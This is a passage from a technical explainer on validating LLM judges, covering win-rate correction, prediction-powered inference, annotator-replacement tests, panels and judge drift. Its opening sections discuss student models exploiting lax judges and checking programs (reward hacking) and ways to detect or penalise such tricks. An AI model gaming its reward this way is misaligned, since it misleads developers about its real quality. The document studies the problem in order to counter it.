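With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 3, a single run gives 1.35 and four rounds give 3.43. The four-round figure is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that every round starts with the same easy gains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, but by less each round.

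The new labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. If gpt-oss-120b had relabelled the Llama student's answers, it would have scored them highly again. People are the obvious source, but their labels are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

Adjusting a judge's instructions takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Wahi spent six rounds tuning a judge of code quality against 54 labelled repositories. Stricter definitions and extra checks did little, but agreement with the labels rose to 52% when the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that only 15 of the 54 labels came from people. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the score first worked better for training, particularly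 with a small judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation leads such a judge to a mistaken score. Developers can also revise the rubric during training or add criteria that penalise known tricks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers both methods useful but notes that neither detects new tricks.

### Checkable rewards and a separate final judge

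A student has much less to exploit when a program compares its answer with ground truth than when a judge scores it. Few open-ended tasks let a program check the whole answer, but many let it check part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for some criteria, the judge only finds the relevant value in the answer, and a tool then scores it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open ones, and the combination did better than either alone. But the program's check has to be exact, because students exploit lax programs as well as lax judges.

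The judge that supplies the reward shouldn't also give the final grade, whatever form the reward takes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel found a decline that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show. But a separate judge can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 came from a different developer than the Qwen judge used to train the Llama student, and it still misjudged the student's answers. Reading 100 answers revealed the problem, which two strong judges had missed.

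The people who check a final judge need to see answers from trained students, since those are the ones likely to mislead it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), for example, the three authors rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, training stage or judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.79 against 0.81). But it rated some harmful responses as less harmful than they did, so they relied on it to track changes during training but not to measure how harmful a response was.

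## How can one test whether a model is good enough for the role?

A judge that works well for one decision can fail at another, so a test has to be designed for the decision at hand. A developer choosing between two students needs a judge whose errors don't favour either of them. For a filter on medical answers, the share of harmful answers that the judge accepts matters far more than its overall agreement with people. For best-of-n selection, the judge has to separate answers to the same prompt. Landesberg found that a judge with a respectable overall correlation lacked this ability.

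Next, people, or a program with access to ground truth, label a random sample of the answers that the judge will grade in practice, from the same students and on the same tasks. The developer then measures the judge's errors for each student and task, uses them to correct the judge's result, and repeats the measurement when the judge or the student changes.

### Why an overall agreement rate is not enough

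A ranking goes wrong when the judge's errors differ from student to student, and one cannot tell from an overall agreement rate whether they do. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with the ground truth on a share r of a student's answers can put the student's average score too high or too low by 1 − r. At 85% agreement, one student's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order.

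They also used GPT-4's answers to MMLU's exam questions, 84% of which are right, to grade a version of Claude and imaginary improved versions of it. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. Yet a judge that was right only 60% of the time, with its errors placed at random, ranked real models almost perfectly.

### Correcting a win rate

Suppose that a judge says a student won 60% of its comparisons with a rival. To correct this figure, the developer needs two rates from the labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of the student's real wins that the judge recognises as wins, and specificity is the share of its real losses that the judge recognises as losses. If p is the true win rate and there are no ties, the judged win rate is

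q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the real wins that the judge recognises, and the second counts the losses that it mistakes for wins. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With q = 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the true win rate is 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58. The correction is small because the judge's errors nearly cancel. Missed wins lower the measured rate by about 9 points, and false wins raise it by about 10.

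Now suppose that the student learned from a model related to the judge, and that preference leakage lowers the judge's specificity to 0.65. The true win rate is then 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50, and the student's lead disappears. A judge with such a preference would probably also correctly identify more of the student's real wins. If its sensitivity rose to 0.90, the true win rate would be 0.45, and the student would be behind. A developer who had measured the judge's error rates on other students would have missed these changes.

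The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then awards wins equally often whether the student won or lost. When the sum is close to 1, a small error in either rate causes a large change in the result.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity precisely takes many labels, even with a decent judge. Suppose people label 200 random comparisons, and the judge grades so many others that q is practically exact. In the first example, uncertainty about the two rates still leaves a 95% margin of about 9 points either way around the 58%. Counting the student's wins among the 200 labels, without using the judge at all, would give a margin of about 7 points. The formula's margin is wider because it uses the labels only to measure the judge, not to count the student's wins.

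Differences between students are harder still to establish. With 100 labelled real losses per student, the difference between a specificity of 0.75 for one student and 0.65 for another could easily be due to chance. A developer who suspects favouritism needs several hundred labelled losses per student to confirm it.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. One version of the method divides the answers into groups, for judges that are accurate on some kinds of answer and poor on others.

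### Prediction-powered inference

A method called prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts with the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on a small set:

estimate = average judge score on N unlabelled answers + average of (label − judge score) on n labelled answers.

Suppose the judge gives the student a win rate of 60% on 10,000 comparisons. On 200 comparisons labelled by people, the student's win rate is 57% according to the people and 61% according to the judge. The corrected estimate is then 60 + (57 − 61) = 56%. The difference in brackets measures the judge's bias on this student, so the estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes.

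A judge whose scores have little to do with the labels would only add noise. A refined version therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average. With the weight that makes the result most precise, it is never less precise than the labels alone. In the example with 200 labels, the margin shrinks from 7 points to about 5.

How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, n labels are worth at most

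n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. A sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75 give a ρ² of about 0.36 here, so 200 labels do the work of about 315.

### The limit on saving labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that this gain is small when the student is at least as good as its judge. Let b be the share of the student's answers that are right, and A the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

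0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

The theorem applies when each answer is either right or wrong, the labelled answers are a random sample, and the correction method is unbiased and uses no information about how the judge's errors depend on the question. Comparing A with b is also fair only if marking an answer is about as hard as producing one. For questions with two possible answers, A is the judge's accuracy.

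The first step of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can achieve lower variance than the weighted form of prediction-powered inference in this setting. The second step is to find how large ρ² can become.

For the second step, hold A and b fixed and vary the judge's specificity, which here means the share of the student's wrong answers that it catches. The correlation is highest at one of the two extremes, where the judge catches either none of the wrong answers or all of them. If it catches none, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches all of them, the best case for a fairly accurate judge is a student exactly as good as the judge, with b = A. Then

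ρ² = (2A − 1) / (2A), which makes 1 / (1 − ρ²) = 2A.

Since A is below 1, the gain stays below a factor of two. (For a judge with A below two thirds, the best case is a student somewhat better than the judge, and ρ² stays below 1/4.)

Suppose a student answers 95% of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also correct 95% of the time. If the judge catches every wrong answer, all its errors are rejections of right answers. It therefore rejects 10% of the answers, and only half of those are wrong. A developer who wants to know how often the student fails still needs people to find out which rejections are correct. The gain is 2 × 0.95, or 1.9.

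The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the student. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the student, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most a factor of four. Using a specially trained judge, or a task that is much easier to check than to do, can therefore save more labels.

In practice, judges usually saved fewer labels than the limit allows. In experiments with 2024 models, the gain on MMLU was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MT-Bench it was always below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it still didn't exceed two when the student was stronger than the judge. Earlier work that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found that a judge added more than 50% to the effective number of labels. These models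 are outdated, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. A developer who needs 1,000 expert labels to evaluate a leading student would still need at least 500 with a judge no better than that student.

### Can the judge replace a human grader?

When a task has no ground truth, one can test whether the model judges as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

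1. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how closely the absent person's label does.

2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as this person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts for both.

3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because a human label takes more time and money. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats this person if its share is reliably above what is left.

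4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of people whom the judge beats, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a trained annotator on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 0.80 of the items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 0.85, which the allowance of 0.15 reduces to 0.70. The judge therefore narrowly beats the annotator (p ≈ 0.05, before the correction for several tests). With half as many items and the same proportions, it would not, so a judge can fail either because it is poor or because the test was too small.

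Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time. On SummEval's news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four examples with human scores.

With an allowance of ε = 0.2, a judge can do worse than an expert somewhat more often than it does better and still count as a replacement. The test also measures how closely a judge agrees with the other annotators, not whether it is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge on their test gives the majority's label, or the average score, so if most annotators accept a confidently stated mistake, the ideal judge does too.

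### A judge that passed on human work and failed on model work

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to exam cases in German law. GPT-5.4-mini scored written solutions out of 100 using a reference solution and a rubric of ten criteria. Three reviewers from a pool of five also scored each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The author of each case added a further score. Of the 45 solutions, 15 were written by a person alone, 15 by a person and an AI together, and 15 by a model.

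The judge did well by ordinary measures. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and on average it was as strict as they were. The reviewers differed widely among themselves, and their highest and lowest scores for the same solution were typically 24 points apart.

Nagl and colleagues then used a version of the test with a single expert, the case author, as the standard. The winning rate is the share of the five reviewers that the judge matches or beats in closeness to the case author's score, with an allowance of 0.2. The judge passed on human-written solutions with a winning rate of 0.60, or three of the five reviewers, but its rate on model-written solutions was 0.00.

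The samples are much too small for a firm conclusion. Each reviewer assessed only nine of the 15 model-written solutions on average, far below the recommended 50, so even a good judge would have had difficulty passing. With five reviewers, the winning rate also moves in steps of 0.2. Nagl and colleagues also used the reviewers as the standard, and in that test the 95% interval for the judge's winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions ran from 0.15 to 0.95. They call the pass a promising direction, not an established result.

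Still, two other findings suggest that the difference is real. The winning rate fell on model-written solutions for all six judges that they tried, including judges from several companies. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings of whether a solution reached the right result also correlated less well with the reviewers' ratings on model work (0.62) than on human work (0.76). Bavaresco and colleagues had found the same pattern with older judges. Passing a test on human writing therefore doesn't show that a judge is good enough to assess student models.

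The weakness did less harm to the overall ranking. Each of the other five judges put the 12 tested systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But the systems' scores ranged from about 38 to 69 points on these cases, and differences that large are easy to detect. Agreement among the judges also doesn't rule out an error they all share.

### Tests with identical answers

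Some of a judge's faults can be detected without labels. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical copies of an answer, where the only correct verdict is a tie. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the signal a camera sensor produces with no light. They also gave each judge the same answer paired with a worse one of similar length. The 102 questions and the labels for the better answers came from RewardBench 2, a public test set.

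| Judge and prompt | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the labelled better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral prompt | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict prompt | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral prompt | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict prompt | 0 of 102 | 79% |

Every row passes the test with copies, and with no failures in 102 tries, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. But with the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B missed the better answer in two out of five cases. A tie counts as a miss here, whereas a judge that readily declares ties will easily pass the test with copies, and one that always declares a tie will pass it every time.

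A judge that passes a test with identical answers can still treat equally good answers unequally, as the judges of 2023 did. In a separate experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. But when it saw 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, each in both orders, it chose the same position both times for 58 of them. It also picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two empty or blank answers. Combining those 80 with the 40 identical ordinary pairs would have given it a failure rate of 67%, although it had failed on none of the 40.

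Usami and colleagues later tested another judge on 485 new questions. The judge passed both tests overall, but with the strict prompt it chose the labelled answer on only 38% of the questions about following precise instructions. A test with copies is worth running because it is quick and a failure is unambiguous, but a judge that passes must still be tested on labelled pairs from each kind of task.

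### Reliability figures that don't measure the judge

Psychologists have long had statistics for measuring the reliability of exams, and some need neither labels nor a second grader. Researchers have begun to apply these statistics to model judges, but Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that they can give the same figure for a faulty judge and a perfect one.

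Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so he knew which points each one contained. KR-20, which measures how consistently the ten points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Since a judge that made no errors would also have scored about 0.52, the low figure is not evidence that Claude was an unreliable judge.

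KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality. If some answers contain nearly every point and others almost none, an answer that contains one point usually contains the others too, and KR-20 is high. In Zhu's simulations with a constant error rate of 4.7%, changing only the spread in answer quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu's other two statistics concern a pass mark. The dependability index can be mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is right. At four pass marks, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 for Claude, whose decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, and from 0.54 to 0.68 for perfect marking. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a result would stay the same with a different sample of checklist points. With a pass mark of five points, it was 0.78 for perfect marking and 0.81 for Claude.

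Labels give a much more useful description of this judge. Claude credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. By the earlier formula for q, a student that really makes 50% of the points would score about 55%, and one that makes 80% would score 82%. The judge's leniency therefore shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 27. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few of the checklist points might remove many of the mistakes.

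Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If the two values are similar, the statistic provides no evidence about the judge.

### When does a panel help?

A panel that decides by majority, like a second judge, helps only if its members tend to make different mistakes. The correlation between their errors measures this. For two judges with equal error rates, this correlation equals kappa calculated on whether each judge is right or wrong. It was 0.5 for the two models that were each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 12%.

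*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model, to predict a panel's accuracy from this correlation. For members that are each right 80% of the time, it gives the following results.

| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
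| 0.7 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit of extra votes is gone at a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation in real panels can be higher. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set with superficially attractive wrong answers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The beta-binomial predictions were always within two percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine.

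Even panels that mixed models from different companies were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. Calderon and colleagues found that panels did no better than a single model with a few examples in its prompt. Before using a panel, a developer can run each candidate on the labelled sample and count how often they are wrong on the same items. A weak model that makes different errors may improve the panel more than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes, though a very weak one will make the majority vote less accurate.

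A panel's voting rule can matter as much as its members. Suppose three judges with independent errors each accept 10% of harmful answers and 90% of safe ones. If all three must accept an answer, only 0.1% of harmful answers get through, but the share of safe answers that get through falls to 73%. That tradeoff is good for a medical filter but bad for ranking students.

### A shorter test for teachers

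A teacher needs less testing than a judge, because the developer can examine its answers before training and the student after it.

The first step is to check a random sample of the teacher's answers against ground truth, separately for each kind of task. If 100 answers contain no error, the true error rate is probably below 3%, but in a set the size of Alpaca's that could still mean about 1,500 wrong answers. If only experts can tell whether an answer is right, a judge model can mark the whole set while experts mark a small part of it, and prediction-powered inference can combine the two sets of marks. The limit on how many labels a judge can save applies here too, so a judge no better than the teacher can at most halve the number of answers the experts need to mark.

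An accurate teacher may still be a poor match for the student, as Chaganti's comparison of teachers for a very small model showed. The second step is therefore to train copies of the same student, each on a different teacher's answers, with the same instructions and settings. The comparison should also include the untrained student with a few examples in its prompt, because it may do nearly as well. Results vary between training runs, so a developer should repeat each run before treating a small difference as real.

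Finally, the developer should grade the copies using tests with known answers where these exist, and otherwise using judges unrelated to the student or any of the teachers. The judges' error rates may still differ between copies, for example if a judge favours one teacher's writing style, so the developer should label some answers from every copy and correct each copy's score separately.

### When the judge changes

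A test result applies only to the judge as the developer set it up. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of a model's weights, the template for its input, the grading instructions, the settings for generating text, the program that reads its verdicts and the software that runs it. If any of these changes, they consider it a new judge. The program that reads the verdicts is easy to overlook. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which judges debated each other, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. The researchers had not kept the judges' original text, so they could not tell how much of the apparent effect of debate came from this rule.

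A newer or larger model is not necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared each Qwen3 model with the next size up, and each MiniMax release with the next. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On PandaLM, a set of answer pairs labelled by people, the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters was slightly less accurate than the one with 1.7 billion (76.9% against 77.9%). A different judge came first on each of the three sets of answer pairs.

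Scores from different judges are not comparable, even when the judges are similar. If a student model scored 7.1 in March and its successor scores 7.4 from a new judge in June, the increase may come from the change of judge. Having the new judge score the old answers too solves this problem. Nagl and colleagues did this when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, and their conclusions about the stronger and weaker groups of systems did not change.

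A developer with black-box access may not know that the judge has changed, because a provider can alter a model or the software around it without changing the model's name. Some providers reduce this risk by offering dated versions, such as the one from October 2025 that Zhu used. But the developer still has to trust the provider's label, because they cannot inspect the weights. With an open model, the developer can keep the file and check that it has not changed.

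For closed models, the best available check is to send the judge the same labelled comparisons at regular intervals. Some verdicts will change by chance. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's probabilities implied that for 43% of pairs, each answer had at least a 20% chance of winning if the judge were asked again. The developer therefore needs to know how many verdicts change between two runs on the same day, and should look into any later run in which many more change.

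The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose 20 of 200 verdicts differ from the previous month's, with 15 going from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the judge has probably become worse at this task. If the split were 10 to 10, the judge's accuracy would be unchanged, but its errors might have moved from one student to another, and the developer would have to measure sensitivity and specificity again for each student.

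The human labels describe the students' answers, so they remain valid when the judge changes. A developer who keeps the answers and labels can immediately use them to test a new judge. But a new student writes new answers, and people need to label some of those.
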